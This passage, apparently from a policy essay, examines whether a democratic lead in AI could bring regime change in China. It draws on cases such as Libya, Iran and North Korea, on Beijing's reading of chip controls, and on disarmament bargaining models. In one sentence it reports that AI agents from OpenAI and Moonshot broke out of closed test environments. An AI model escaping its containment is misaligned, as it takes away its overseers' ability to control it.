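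Venezuela may still become a democracy. It was one for decades before Hugo Chávez, and the opposition candidate Edmundo González won more than twice as many votes as Maduro in 2024, a result the government suppressed. Panama was in a similar position in 1989, when its ruler, Manuel Noriega, annulled an election that the opposition was winning. American troops removed him, the opposition's candidate became president, and Panama has been a democracy since. In Venezuela, the United States instead left Maduro's deputy in charge, so any transition depends on her government agreeing to hold an election it could lose.

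In Iran, American and Israeli strikes killed the supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, on 28 February. Donald Trump told Iranians that "now is the time to seize control of your destiny", as The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Trump talks regime change in Iran after strikes* (2026) reports, but no uprising brought the government down. On 8 March the Assembly of Experts, the body of clerics that chooses the supreme leader, picked Khamenei's son Mojtaba. ABP Live's *Who Controls Iran After Khamenei?* (2026) reports that he had not appeared in public by late November, though officials had published written messages in his name and said he was alive.

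Who really governs Iran is less clear. According to *Iran is functioning without a supreme leader*, carried by Hindustan Times, six men now make most of the big decisions together, four of them current or former military commanders. Salem (2026), in *Iran’s hardliners warn of a ‘coup’ as US truce comes under pressure*, describes mourners at Khamenei's funeral chanting "death to the compromiser" at the president, Masoud Pezeshkian. But Outlook India's *Who Runs Iran As Mojtaba Khamenei Continues To Rule From The Shadows?* found no official sign that the constitution's procedure for replacing an incapacitated leader had begun.

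Some social rules have loosened. More women go unveiled, though this began before the war, and some restaurants in Tehran serve wine. Iranians still can't vote the system out. If the commanders permanently took over from the clerics, Geddes and colleagues might count this as a change of regime, but one autocracy would have replaced another.

### What better AI could change

As of October 2025, the United States had never ousted a foreign leader through airpower alone, according to Downes and O'Rourke. Four months later, American and Israeli strikes killed Khamenei. To capture or kill a leader, an attacker has to find him and get past his defences. AI that could search intercepted messages or break into military networks would help with both.

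AI might also make covert operations more likely to succeed. It could help an intelligence service identify discontented officials, keep its contacts with them secret, and deceive the security forces, as the CIA's radio station did in Guatemala. The service's AI would have to be better than China's, because the Chinese police would be looking for the same officials. An AI lead might therefore matter more for covert operations than for ordinary repression.

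If AI raised the success rate of covert support for dissidents from 10% to 50%, and democracy still followed one forced breakdown in five, the chance that an attempt would produce a democracy would rise from 2% to 10%. These figures are only an illustration because they combine two different sets of cases, but they show that a better method of overthrowing governments would still rarely produce a democracy unless what comes afterwards improved too.

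AI could help with some of the problems that follow a government's removal. American officials in Iraq had few Arabic speakers and knew little about the ministries they were running. An AI system could translate, keep paying salaries and pensions, and warn against sending an army home with its weapons. It would be much less able to persuade rival groups to share power, or to make a leader legitimate when people believe foreigners chose him.

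Amodei supports disrupting autocracies from the inside, which could mean something more limited than overthrowing them, such as sabotaging their surveillance systems. Geddes and colleagues suggest that aid to peaceful opposition groups is more likely to lead to democracy than aid to armed groups or military intervention. Serbia's experience supports this, since the United States spent tens of millions of dollars on Milošević's opponents before he lost the 2000 election. An intelligence service with better AI might likewise protect Chinese dissidents from the police. But the dissidents have no election to win, and the Party could call them foreign agents if it exposed the help.

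Covert pressure could also make a negotiated end to a regime less likely. Geddes and colleagues found that when a ruling-party regime gave way to democracy, 80% of its leaders escaped exile, prison and death, compared with 36% when a new autocracy took over. Chinese leaders who feared losing power would have a strong reason to prefer democracy to a coup, if they trusted the people offering it. But they would be unlikely to trust a foreign government that was secretly working to destroy theirs.

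### If the government has nuclear weapons

None of the governments that outsiders overthrew in these studies had nuclear weapons, and neither did Venezuela or Iran. China has at least 600 nuclear warheads, so the historical record provides very little evidence about what would happen if a foreign operation overthrew its government.

Amodei doubts that nuclear deterrence would hold against a country with powerful AI, because the country might use it to track submarines, manipulate the people who operate the weapons, or attack the satellites that detect launches. He is mainly worried about what an autocracy could do to democracies, but democracies with an AI lead might be able to do the same to China. An operation that disabled 99% of China's warheads would still leave six, so it would have to succeed almost completely.

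Those weapons would still need guarding after the government fell. For about three days during the Moscow coup of August 1991, the plotters cut Gorbachev off from the communications he needed to control Soviet nuclear weapons. In a longer struggle, rival commanders might each hold some of the weapons and claim the right to use them. AI might help outsiders find the warheads, but taking them from soldiers who refused to give them up could start a nuclear war.

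The outsiders would therefore have a strong reason to support whichever general could keep the warheads safe, even if he ruled as a dictator. George H. W. Bush had a similar reason to prefer a weakened Soviet Union to fifteen new states. Even in Venezuela, which had no nuclear weapons, the United States chose to work with Maduro's deputy.

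## How does Beijing read American technology controls?

Long before countries competed over AI, Chinese leaders expected the West to try to change their government. If they see chip controls as part of that attempt, they are more likely to tighten political control at home and less likely to trust an American offer.

### The fear of peaceful evolution

The Party uses "peaceful evolution" to describe the danger that the West will transform socialist states without a war, through trade, culture and support for people who want change. The idea came from American speeches in the late 1950s, when John Foster Dulles, the US secretary of state, said he hoped that peaceful change would free the communist countries. Kennan had predicted a similar mellowing. According to the memoirs of Bo Yibo, a senior Party leader, Mao Zedong circulated several of Dulles's speeches to colleagues in November 1959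 as a warning.

Deng Xiaoping returned to the idea in November 1989, two weeks after the Berlin Wall opened. He told Julius Nyerere, the former president of Tanzania, that Western countries were waging "a third world war without gunsmoke" to turn socialist countries capitalist.

American leaders gave officials in Beijing some grounds for suspicion. A suspicious official could see engagement as a slower way to bring down the Party, even though Americans remember it as the friendly policy. In 1993, Warren Christopher said that the United States sought a "peaceful evolution" in China, which was the Party's own term for a Western effort to end its rule without war. Clinton argued in 2000 that trade would weaken the Party's hold on people's lives.

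The Chinese Communist Party's General Office issued Document No. 9 in April 2013, five months after Xi Jinping became Party leader. The magazine ChinaFile later published an English translation. The document lists seven ideas that it considers false and that officials had to resist: Western constitutional democracy, universal values, civil society, neoliberal economics, Western-style journalism, "historical nihilism" (criticism of the Party's past), and doubts about whether China's reforms were still socialist. It accuses Western embassies, media and charities in China of spreading Western values and cultivating opponents of the government. It tells officials to keep the media under Party control.

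Document No. 9 is better evidence of what leaders believe than a speech or an editorial, because the Party meant it for its own officials and tried to keep it secret. In 2015 a court sentenced Gao Yu, a 71-year-old journalist, to seven years in prison for leaking it.

### Security means the Party's security

In April 2014 Xi introduced the "comprehensive national security concept". He listed eleven kinds of security, including military, economic, ecological and nuclear, and called political security the fundamental one. Political security is Beijing's official term for protecting Communist Party rule. The definition of national security in a 2015 law puts the state's political power ahead of sovereignty and territory, and in December 2020 Xi told the Politburo to put political security first.

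American officials usually justify chip controls by saying they concern weapons, not China's form of government. But under Chinese doctrine, technology and the economy are parts of a single system that protects the Party, so anything that weakens them is at least indirectly a political threat.

### What the Party learned from Moscow

In a January 2013 speech, which the Party journal *Qiushi* published in 2019, Xi blamed the Soviet collapse on a struggle over ideas. He said people had rejected Soviet history, Lenin and Stalin until nobody knew what to believe. He added that Party organisations had stopped working and the army was no longer under the Party's command. According to an account of a private speech a month earlier, he complained that nobody had been man enough to resist when the end came.

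Chinese Party historians have disagreed about why the Soviet Union collapsed. David Shambaugh reviewed their work in *China's Communist Party* (2008) and found that many at first blamed Gorbachev and Western subversion. Later studies put more weight on a stagnant economy, heavy military spending and a Soviet Party that had become rigid and remote. These findings supported efforts to make the Chinese Party more competent and to recruit more widely. But a group around Li Shenming, at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, continued to argue that the decline began when Nikita Khrushchev denounced Stalin in 1956. Officials across China had to watch the group's documentaries.

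Western historians such as Kotkin and Zubok would accept part of Xi's account, because they also think Gorbachev's reforms destroyed the institutions that held the Soviet Union together. But many people in the West conclude that a communist system under strain must eventually open up, while Xi concludes that opening up destroys it. A Chinese leader who shared Xi's view would respond to the strain of a democratic lead in AI by tightening discipline, the opposite of the opening that such a lead is hoped to produce.

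A Party that fears economic stagnation and isolation has good reasons to keep trading with the United States, even while it suspects American motives.

### How officials describe the chip controls

Three weeks before the controls of October 2022, Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, said that the United States had to keep "as large of a lead as possible" in certain technologies, including advanced chips. It had previously tried only to stay a couple of generations ahead. The day after the controls came out, a Chinese foreign ministry spokeswoman accused the United States of abusing export controls to preserve its technological hegemony.

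In March 2023 Xi told business representatives that Western countries led by the United States were pursuing "all-round containment, encirclement and suppression" of China. Chinese leaders rarely named the United States so directly. Xi also had a domestic reason to do so, because the economy had grown by only 3% the year before and his audience had suffered from his policies. That November he told Biden that suppressing Chinese technology would deprive the Chinese people of their right to development.

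Sullivan had replied in April that the measures were narrow and not a "technology blockade", but Chinese officials have not accepted this. After new American restrictions in November 2026, spokesperson Guo Jiakun called the controls "economic coercion and long-arm jurisdiction", according to Global Times' *China reiterates stance on US export controls after Trump’s chip remarks*.

In these statements, officials accuse Washington of holding back China's growth. They do not usually claim that the chip controls are a plot to overthrow the Party. Their fear of subversion is mainly about information.

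### Chen Yixin's six risks

Chen Yixin, the minister of state security, set out the government's fears about AI on 13 September 2026 in *China Cyberspace*, a magazine run by the internet regulator. Vesti.bg (2026), a Bulgarian retelling of a Newsweek report, lists six risks and puts the security of the regime first. The others are attacks on infrastructure, foreign spying, export controls on technology, difficulty governing society, and the use of AI in war.

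The Business Times' *China spy chief warns of AI risks as Anthropic CEO urges brakes* quotes Chen warning that adversaries could use AI to "directly threaten China's political security". He feared that "hostile forces" would use deepfakes, generated text and social media bots to invent political rumours and turn people against each other. Cowhig (2026) translated the article into English and explains that AI can now produce varied, persuasive and apparently human messages at industrial scale.

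Amodei's AI version of Popović would also be persuasive, personal and available to everybody. Amodei wants it to tell the truth, whereas Chen writes about rumours, but this difference would not reassure Beijing. In January 2020, Wuhan police reprimanded the doctor Li Wenliang for spreading false statements after he warned colleagues about a new virus.

Chen's fear also has some factual basis. Reuters reported in March 2024, citing former American officials, that Trump had authorised the CIA in 2019 to use fake online identities to turn public opinion in China against its government.

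Chen warned that countries ahead in AI might use national security as a reason to restrict technology, monopolise standards and keep their models closed. He wanted China to rely on itself and the Party to control the internet and data. He didn't suggest slowing down, and in Cowhig's translation he calls AI a strategic industry and "the main arena of global technological competition".

### The replies to Amodei

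Amodei had published *We Must Pace the Frontier* the day before. Chen did not mention it, and The Business Times found no sign that anyone had coordinated the timing.

Global Times, a nationalist newspaper owned by the Party, responded that Amodei's proposal sounded reasonable but had a hidden agenda. The newsletter writer Alberto quotes it as accusing him of wanting to "exclude China from the global AI governance system". China Daily, also part of the state press, asked whether the people warning about a monster had found a new danger or were just worried about their competitors.

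Global Times had a point, because Amodei did propose to widen the American lead while asking for international coordination. But Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, cautions that these articles may not reflect what Chinese leaders worry about. He thinks the articles came from a strong belief that American labs mean to keep China in second place.

Chinese regulators share some of Amodei's concern about safety. Vesti.bg reports that in May three government bodies published a joint policy meant to prevent an "operational loss of control" over AI. This work seems to have sped up after agents built by OpenAI and the Chinese company Moonshot broke out of closed test environments.

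Chinese observers may also misjudge why Americans want a lead in AI. Zhang told a Chinese man who had worked around AI for years that Amodei wants export controls because he believes democracies should dominate AI. The man found this almost too simple to believe. Zhang says political analysts in Beijing study company accounts and opinion polls expecting to find a coordinated plan against China, and often overlook sincere conviction. If she is right, they might dismiss both American hopes that China will become freer and an American promise to leave its government alone.

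### Did the controls provoke China's response?

The Chinese government has spent heavily on domestic chipmaking, discouraged companies from buying American chips, and tightened its rules on information and spying. It began much of this before October 2022.

American controls seem to have changed what Chinese companies did more than what Beijing wanted. Beijing launched its main state chip fund in 2014 with about 139 billion yuan, around the time it adopted the aim of making most of its own chips. A second round of 204 billion yuan followed in 2019, and a third of 344 billion yuan (about $47 billion) in 2024, slightly more than the first two combined. Until 2018, however, many Chinese companies preferred American chips because they were better. That year Washington briefly cut off the telecoms company ZTE from American parts and nearly destroyed it, and in 2019 it restricted sales to Huawei.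 After that, private companies had their own reasons to help Chinese suppliers improve.

American policy had a clearer effect on chip purchases. In May 2023 China barred operators of critical infrastructure from buying from Micron, an American memory chip maker. In 2025 Chinese officials questioned Nvidia about possible back doors in its H20 chip, discouraged companies from buying it, and then told large technology firms to stop ordering another Nvidia chip. China had worried about American hardware since Edward Snowden exposed American spying in 2013, but its officials had not previously discouraged companies from buying the AI chips they most needed.

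Loosening the controls did not undo this. Trump allowed sales of the stronger H200, but in November 2026 Scott Bessent, the US treasury secretary, described "a paucity of orders" from China as it tried to build its own chips (AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026)). Nvidia had already stopped shipping the H200 to China by then. A company that depends on American chips has to consider that the next administration, or even the current one, may cut it off again.

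The controls explain much less about China's censorship and its measures against spying. The Great Firewall is more than twenty years old. In spring 2023 police raided or questioned several foreign consulting firms, and in July a revised anti-espionage law extended the definition of spying to cover any documents or data related to national security. But China's legislature had begun considering the draft law in August 2022, before the chip controls, and the government already had reason to worry about the CIA's network of sources in China. The rivalry over AI may still have led Beijing to apply its rules more strictly. In early 2025 the Wall Street Journal reported that the authorities had told leading AI researchers and entrepreneurs to avoid travelling to the United States.

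### Would softer American words help?

One view is that Beijing would see hostile intent whatever Washington said. Document No. 9 supports this view, because the Party issued it when the United States was still encouraging trade and had no broad controls on AI chips. In May 2022 Antony Blinken, the secretary of state, said that the United States did not seek to transform China's political system. Biden gave Xi a similar assurance in November, according to the Chinese account of their meeting. Four months later Xi accused the United States of containing China.

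This sequence is weaker evidence than it looks, because the chip controls came between Blinken's speech and Xi's. Xi might have believed Blinken's assurances about China's political system and still concluded that the United States wanted to hold China back. He might also have judged the United States by its actions rather than its assurances.

The other view is that open talk of regime change helps Chinese hardliners win arguments. Something similar happened after 1989, when Party conservatives campaigned against "peaceful evolution" and used the campaign to attack market reforms, questioning whether each one was socialist or capitalist. Deng had himself warned of Western subversion, but others used the warning to block changes he wanted. In 1992, at 87, he had to tour southern China to get the reforms moving again.

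American remarks have also affected specific Chinese decisions. In July 2025 Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, said that the United States was not selling China even its third-best chips and wanted Chinese developers to become "addicted" to American technology. The Financial Times reported that some Chinese leaders found this insulting and that his comments helped prompt officials to discourage purchases of the H20. If a careless remark about chips could influence Chinese policy, a stated plan to end Party rule probably could too.

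Hardliners have plenty of such statements to use. In 2024 Matt Pottinger, Trump's former deputy national security adviser, and the congressman Mike Gallagher argued in *Foreign Affairs* that the United States should aim to win its contest with China, not just manage it. They hoped that the Chinese people would then explore less repressive forms of government.

It is hard to know how much this matters today, because Xi has removed most visible rivals and outsiders can't observe debates among those who remain. The two views are also compatible. Softer words might not persuade Xi that the United States is friendly, but they would give his officials one less reason to reject an agreement they otherwise wanted.

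### The AI dialogue of 2026

The American and Chinese governments held one meeting on AI in Geneva in May 2024, where the Chinese side complained about American restrictions. When Trump visited Beijing in May 2026, he and Xi agreed to start a regular dialogue. TAG24's *Beijing urges US to work with China to promote AI governance* quotes Bessent saying he wanted to keep powerful models away from "non-state actors". Sun Chenghao, a scholar at Tsinghua University, suggested discussing chip exports in separate meetings to improve the atmosphere.

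The first session took place in September as part of a round of trade talks, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI, to maintain close communication* (2026). During Xi's state visit to Washington later that month, the leaders agreed to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents, less than two weeks after the Chinese press attacked Amodei's essay. If the essay angered Chinese leaders, it didn't stop them from making a deal with Trump, who had rejected Amodei's call for a slowdown.

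The talks also continued despite new chip controls. On 16 November 2026 the US Commerce Department restricted Chinese access to advanced chips in overseas data centres. Two days later Xi welcomed Trump to Shenzhen. According to Bessent, they agreed that a human must always be involved in major military decisions that use AI. The Chinese account is vaguer. It refers to keeping AI under human control but specifies no limits on military systems, according to Centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus*.

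China threatened countermeasures against the new controls but had not imposed any by late November. On 24 November it extended its suspension of a ban on exporting gallium and other critical minerals to the United States. The Straits Times' *China's Xi plays long game on US chip retaliation after Nvidia saga* suggests that Xi wants stable relations before a Party congress in 2027, and that Beijing is waiting to see how strictly Washington enforces the rules. The next session of the AI dialogue was due on 27 November, according to Taiwan's United Daily News.

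Beijing can therefore make agreements with a government it suspects of trying to contain it. But the Party gives up very little in these agreements, and none requires China to accept a smaller role in AI. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, quoted in The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, considers a grand bargain very unlikely for the foreseeable future. He thinks Trump is willing to talk partly because Trump is confident that the United States is ahead.

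The governments also disagree about who should write the rules. Amodei wants democracies to coordinate first and bring in authoritarian governments later. Guo said in September that the United Nations should be the main channel, according to Xinhua's *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue* (2026). China has a veto in the UN Security Council and many friendly governments in the General Assembly.

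Disagreement over political security could hamper even the incident channel. An investor quoted by The Straits Times asks whether an "incident" would include a stolen model, an AI-enabled intrusion or a market crash. That list omits threats to political security, which Chen fears most. If an American AI service told millions of Chinese people how to organise a protest, Beijing would probably call it an attack, while many Americans would call it free speech.

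## How do regime-change aims affect disarmament bargains?

Under an AI bargain, China would give up something that might later protect the Communist Party from foreign pressure. Other governments have faced a similar choice over nuclear weapons, and they had to judge, among other things, whether those making the offer wanted them out of power.

### Threats and promises

In *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), James Fearon asked why states fight when war is so destructive that both sides would usually do better with a deal. One of his answers was the commitment problem, in which a deal fails because one side cannot make its promise of future restraint believable, and no court or police force can make a powerful state keep its word. This can happen even when both sides understand each other perfectly and neither wants war.

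The commitment problem is especially bad when states are bargaining over a source of power. In 1939 Stalin demanded some tiny islands in the Gulf of Finland, apparently to defend Leningrad. The Finns refused, largely because they feared he would use the islands to press them for more, and the Soviet Union invaded. Powell (2006) traces this and Fearon's other kinds of commitment problem to the same mechanism, in which a large, rapid shift in power gives one side a reason to break its word.

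A threat works only if it comes with a believable promise not to carry it out if the target complies. The economist Thomas Schelling pointed out in 1966 that "One more step and I shoot" works only if the other person believes he will be safe if he stops. Cebul, Dafoe and Monteiro, in *Coercion and the Credibility of Assurances*, argue that power makes a state's threats more believable but its promises less so, because a strong state can easily come back and demand more.

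They tested this in 2018 on 1,028 Americans, who read about an imaginary crisis in which China demanded that the United States recognise its claim to islands administered by Japan. Some respondents read that China was the stronger power in the region, and some that it had kept an earlier territorial deal with Vietnam. If China had kept that deal, respondents trusted its promise more and were about 13% less willing to resist. If it was stronger, they trusted its promise less but took its threat more seriously, and overall they were less willing to resist. But the respondents were not rulers, who might lose their jobs or their lives by giving in.

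### What a ruler would want in return

Suppose a ruler values staying in power at V. His chance of removal is q0 if he keeps his weapons programme and q1 if he gives it up. Keeping it is worth (1 − q0) × V to him, while giving it up is worth (1 − q1) × V plus the benefits of the deal, B. He accepts the deal only if B is at least (q1 − q0) × V.

If V is 100, q0 is 0.1 and q1 is 0.3, the benefits must be worth at least 20. If the other side then declares that it wants regime change, and this raises q1 to 0.6, the benefits must be worth at least 50.

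A hostile power might try to remove the ruler whether or not he disarms, so declaring that aim could raise his chance of being removed even if he keeps the programme (q0). If this chance and his chance of being removed after disarming rose equally, he would demand the same compensation for disarming. He demands more when the programme protects him, because a ruler with a determined enemy loses more by giving up that protection.

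The example also assumes that the ruler values the benefits even if he loses power. If he can enjoy them only while he rules, he needs benefits worth about 29 in the first case and 125 in the second. The second figure is more than staying in power is worth to him.

### Libya's bargain

Muammar Gaddafi took power in Libya in 1969 and soon began trying to get a nuclear weapon. In April 1986, after Libyan-backed terrorists bombed a Berlin nightclub, American aircraft struck Libya and hit one of his homes. Pauly (2025) argues in *The Art of Coercion* that the Reagan administration then wanted to remove Gaddafi, which left nothing to bargain over. Gaddafi kept the programme, and in 1988 a Libyan bomb destroyed an airliner over Lockerbie in Scotland, killing 270 people. A senior Libyan official later said that Libya had tried to offer up its nuclear programme before the United Nations imposed sanctions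 in 1992, but had found little interest.

In Pauly's account, a deal became possible in 1998, when the United States stopped demanding Gaddafi's removal. The United States and Britain also separated their demands, so that the UN would lift its sanctions if Libya handed over two suspects in the Lockerbie bombing, while American sanctions would depend on Libya's weapons programmes. Libya handed over the suspects in April 1999, and secret talks began the next month.

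After the attacks of 11 September 2001, Gaddafi feared an American attack, and he first responded by buying more nuclear equipment. He paid the Pakistani nuclear smuggler A. Q. Khan at least $100 million for a plant with 10,000 centrifuges, the machines that enrich uranium. In early 2003, shortly before the invasion of Iraq, his son Seif approached British intelligence about a deal. Gaddafi still feared that if he admitted to having a weapons programme, the Americans would use the admission to justify an attack.

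That October, American and British agents seized centrifuge parts from a ship bound for Libya. They showed the Libyans what they knew but kept the seizure secret. Seif said the secrecy had reassured his father. When American troops captured Saddam Hussein on 13 December, Gaddafi hesitated again. The British prime minister, Tony Blair, called him and promised a positive response, and Libya announced its decision on 19 December.

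This timing casts doubt on the claim that the Iraq war frightened Gaddafi into disarming, though fear probably contributed. The Congressional Research Service's *Disarming Libya* also stresses thirty years of sanctions, which had limited oil exports and stunted the economy. The sanctions gave Gaddafi a reason to want a deal, and Blair's assurances made a deal seem less dangerous.

Libya gave up its centrifuges, uranium compounds and a warhead design. It also agreed to admit inspectors and to destroy its chemical weapons and longer-range missiles. In return, the United States lifted most of its sanctions in 2004. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Lifts More Sanctions on Libya* describes some of this relief as a reward for progress. The United States restored full diplomatic relations on 31 May 2006, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Libya* (2010), and removed Libya from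 its list of state sponsors of terrorism. In June 2006 Britain signed a letter in which it and Libya promised not to use force against each other's territory or political independence.

The United States never gave Libya a formal written security guarantee, though William Burns, who led some of the earlier talks, had told the Libyans that Washington had no interest in regime change. By late 2004 the Libyans were already frustrated because the security assurances and weapons they expected had not come, according to Stimson Center's *Lessons from Libya's Nuclear Disarmament 20 Years On*. Within two years, many officials told a researcher that they regretted the decision to disarm, according to Wilson Center's *Giving Up on the Bomb*. Others had been more hopeful, and *Relinquished Nuclear Powers* (Braut-Hegghammer, 2013) quotes a Libyan claim that the bomb had endangered the country and that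 "today the whole world will defend Libya".

### The intervention of 2011

Libyans rose against Gaddafi in February 2011. By mid-March his forces were close to Benghazi, the main city held by the uprising, and he had promised to show the rebels no mercy. The UN Security Council authorised force to protect civilians, with China and Russia abstaining. American, British and French forces began bombing on 19 March, and NATO soon took command. In April, Barack Obama and the leaders of Britain and France wrote that they could not imagine a future for Libya with Gaddafi in power. On 20 October NATO aircraft hit his convoy as he fled the city of Sirte, and rebels caught and killed him.

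Pauly thinks Britain and the United States broke their promises. Supporters of the intervention can reply that the bargain was about weapons and didn't permit Gaddafi to massacre his opponents. But a ruler deciding whether to disarm will probably care more about how Gaddafi died than about why NATO intervened.

There is little sign that anyone planned to trick Gaddafi. In the memoirs Pauly consulted, Obama's senior advisers barely mention the 2003 bargain when they describe the decision to intervene in Libya. Obama recalled only that a few younger staff worried that countries such as Iran might decide they needed nuclear weapons. Blair and George W. Bush may have been sincere in 2003, but by 2011 both had left office and their successors faced a different crisis. A leader's sincerity is therefore not enough to make such a promise reliable.

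### Could the programme have protected him?

Braut-Hegghammer (2016) acknowledges in *Why Saddam and Gaddafi Failed to get the Bomb* that other countries would have been much more reluctant to bomb Libya if it had possessed nuclear weapons, but she adds that Libya's programme had failed repeatedly for three decades. The Wilson Center's *Unclear Physics* says Iraq almost managed to build a bomb, while Libya "did not come close". Gaddafi claimed in 2009 that Libya had been close to making one, according to NTI's *Libya Nuclear Chronology* (2011), though he had an obvious reason to exaggerate what he had given up. Pauly reports that in 2002 Libya had only one working set of nine centrifuges and tested its machines without uranium.

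With eight more years, Libya might have got the plant it ordered from Khan working. But it was short of trained engineers, and Western spies had penetrated Khan's network. Gaddafi would also have remained under American sanctions and might have been attacked before he had a usable weapon. Libya still had about half its mustard gas when the uprising began, and this did not save him, though Libya had already crushed the bombs meant to carry the gas.

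The nuclear program Gaddafi gave up therefore offered him little protection. In the example, q1 was probably only slightly higher than q0, so a modest reward was enough. A working bomb would have been worth far more to him. It could not have stopped Libyans from rebelling, but it might have deterred NATO from intervening, and his forces had been winning until NATO began bombing them.

### North Korea and the "Libya model"

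Within days of the first air strikes, a North Korean official said that Libya's disarmament had been a way of "coaxing the victim with sweet words to disarm itself", as The National Interest's *Nuclear Weapons and the Libyan Intervention* reports.

The comparison returned in 2018, while Donald Trump and Kim Jong Un were planning their first summit. In April, John Bolton, Trump's national security adviser, said the administration had in mind the "Libya model" of 2003 and 2004. He apparently meant that North Korea should hand over its whole programme quickly and be rewarded afterwards. Bolton had not helped to negotiate the Libyan deal; according to Pauly, the White House kept him out of the talks because officials feared that hardliners would wreck them.

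A North Korean vice-minister accused the Americans of trying to impose Libya's fate on his country and threatened to call off the summit. Trump then said he was not following the Libya model and offered Kim strong protection. But he called what happened to Libya "total decimation" and said the same would probably happen to North Korea without a deal. Vice-President Mike Pence repeated the threat four days later. A North Korean official called Pence a "political dummy", and Trump cancelled the summit on 24 May.

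Trump and Kim met in Singapore on 12 June after all. Trump promised security guarantees, and Kim promised to work towards complete denuclearization. Their second summit, in Hanoi in February 2019, broke down over how much North Korea would dismantle and how many sanctions the United States would lift. North Korea kept its weapons. Talk of Libya nearly prevented the Singapore summit, but the Hanoi talks might have failed even if no one had mentioned Libya.

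### The Iran nuclear deal

In July 2015 Iran reached an agreement with the United States, Britain, France, Germany, Russia and China. Iran removed about two-thirds of its installed centrifuges, gave up nearly all its enriched uranium and accepted close inspection. The other countries lifted their sanctions over its nuclear program.

Iran agreed to the 2015 nuclear deal less than four years after Gaddafi's death, which is good evidence that events in Libya had not made such bargains impossible. Iran's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, complained that the United States backed out of its commitments. Pauly argues that American negotiators overcame this distrust by separating the nuclear sanctions from other sanctions and publicly discouraging an Israeli attack.

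On 8 May 2018, during preparations for the Singapore summit, Trump withdrew from the Iran nuclear deal and began to restore sanctions. International inspectors had repeatedly reported that Iran was keeping to the deal's limits. Trump said he wanted a better agreement. But Bolton, by then his national security adviser, had told an Iranian opposition group in 2017 that the United States should make overthrowing Iran's government its declared policy.

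Iran stayed within the limits for about a year and then began to exceed them. By 2021 it was enriching some uranium to 60%, close to the level used in weapons. It made no new deal with Trump before he left office that January, despite severe economic losses.

The withdrawal also made future American offers worth less. If a ruler thinks he has only a 60% chance of receiving the promised benefits, an offer has to promise 33 for him to value it at 20, and 83 for him to value it at 50. American and Israeli strikes killed Khamenei in February 2026, which gave Iran's rulers a more direct reason for distrust.

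Pauly admits that an earlier Iranian decision is largely inconsistent with his theory. After the United States invaded Iraq in 2003, Iran scaled back its effort to build a bomb, although Washington had done little to reassure it. A frightening enough threat can apparently win concessions with little reassurance, though Iran kept its programme and hid part of it.

### How much does Libya explain?

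North Korea tested nuclear weapons in 2006 and 2009, so the later intervention in Libya cannot explain why it built them. It had fought the United States in the Korean War, American troops were still stationed in South Korea, and its economy had fallen far behind the South's. Nuclear weapons also gave it status and something to bargain with. In February 2012, four months after Gaddafi's death, it agreed to suspend nuclear tests in return for food aid, though the agreement collapsed within weeks over a planned rocket launch.

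Libya's example gave North Korean leaders a convincing public argument for keeping weapons they already wanted. They may also have believed the argument, but outsiders can't tell how much it influenced them, because a government that had never intended to disarm would have made the same argument.

South Africa is the only country to have built its own nuclear weapons and then given them up. Soon after taking office in 1989, President F. W. de Klerk decided to dismantle them. Cuban troops were leaving Angola and the Soviet threat was fading, so he had less need to deter an invasion. The bombs were no use against the uprising at home. He was also preparing to negotiate with Nelson Mandela's party, and some historians think his government didn't want that party to inherit the bombs.

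De Klerk could therefore disarm without making his government's removal much more likely. His decision is poor evidence of what a ruler would do if he intended to stay in power and thought his weapons kept foreigners from overthrowing him.

### Two offers to Beijing

Under the proposed AI bargain, rivals would only have to stop competing in AI to receive benefits. China would keep its nuclear arsenal, so it would still be far harder to attack than Libya was. If nuclear weapons continued to protect China, falling behind in AI would put the Party in little additional danger, and Beijing might accept fairly modest benefits in return.

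But if Amodei is right to doubt that nuclear deterrence would hold against powerful AI, China would give up part of its protection by giving up its AI programme. The more decisive a democratic lead in AI would be, the more dangerous it would be for China to accept it.

*Situational Awareness* proposes that the United States address this by promising non-interference once it has plainly won. Such a large lead could reduce the benefits needed for a deal by raising q0, because continuing to compete would no longer protect the Party much. If q0 rose to 0.5 and q1 was 0.6, the benefits would need to be worth only 10. Chinese leaders would still have to believe that accepting the offer made them safer than refusing it. If they expected the United States to remove them either way, they would have no reason to accept.

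Aschenbrenner himself thinks an early AI arms treaty would be unstable, because a country could gain a decisive advantage by secretly breaking it. A promise of non-interference by the United States has a similar weakness, because the United States would already have a decisive advantage and he names nothing that would stop it from breaking the promise later.

The other offer comes from people who expect the regime to fall, whether or not they are planning a coup. In Corr's plan, for example, AI helps Chinese citizens get past the censor and organise for democracy, so some of the benefits on offer endanger the Party. Suppose an AI service is worth 25 to a ruler who values staying in power at 100. If the service raises his chance of removal by 0.3, his expected loss is 30, so he is better off without it. Beijing might therefore accept new medicines but refuse chatbots.

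An American president could honestly say he did not want regime change while influential supporters of the deal said they expected it, and Chinese officials could read both statements. They also remember that China let the 2011 UN resolution on Libya pass and then saw NATO help overthrow the government. That October, China joined Russia in vetoing a resolution on Syria.

Pauly's account of Libya suggests some ways to make a promise to China more believable. Washington could keep an AI agreement separate from its disputes with Beijing over human rights and Taiwan, so that China would get the benefits of accepting AI limits even if those disputes continued. It could also keep officials who want regime change out of the talks. But the Libyan talks were secret, while a coalition of democracies would have to debate its terms in public. A later president could also withdraw from the deal, as Trump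 did from the Iran nuclear deal.

Smaller concessions would help more. Fearon notes that a bargain over a source of power breaks down only if even the smallest possible concession greatly changes the balance of power. China could, for example, limit the size of its new models for one year in return for one year's supply of chips, and keep its data centres in case the United States broke the agreement. This would be much safer for China than giving up its AI programme. But China could then start competing again, which people who want a permanent lead are trying to prevent.

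## What are the risks of shutting a rival out permanently?

A permanent democratic lead might eventually change China and still do more harm than good. China could start a war before it fell too far behind. The leading side could build AI that it couldn't control, or abuse the power that AI gave it. People in the excluded countries could go without better medicine for decades.

### Attacking before it is too late

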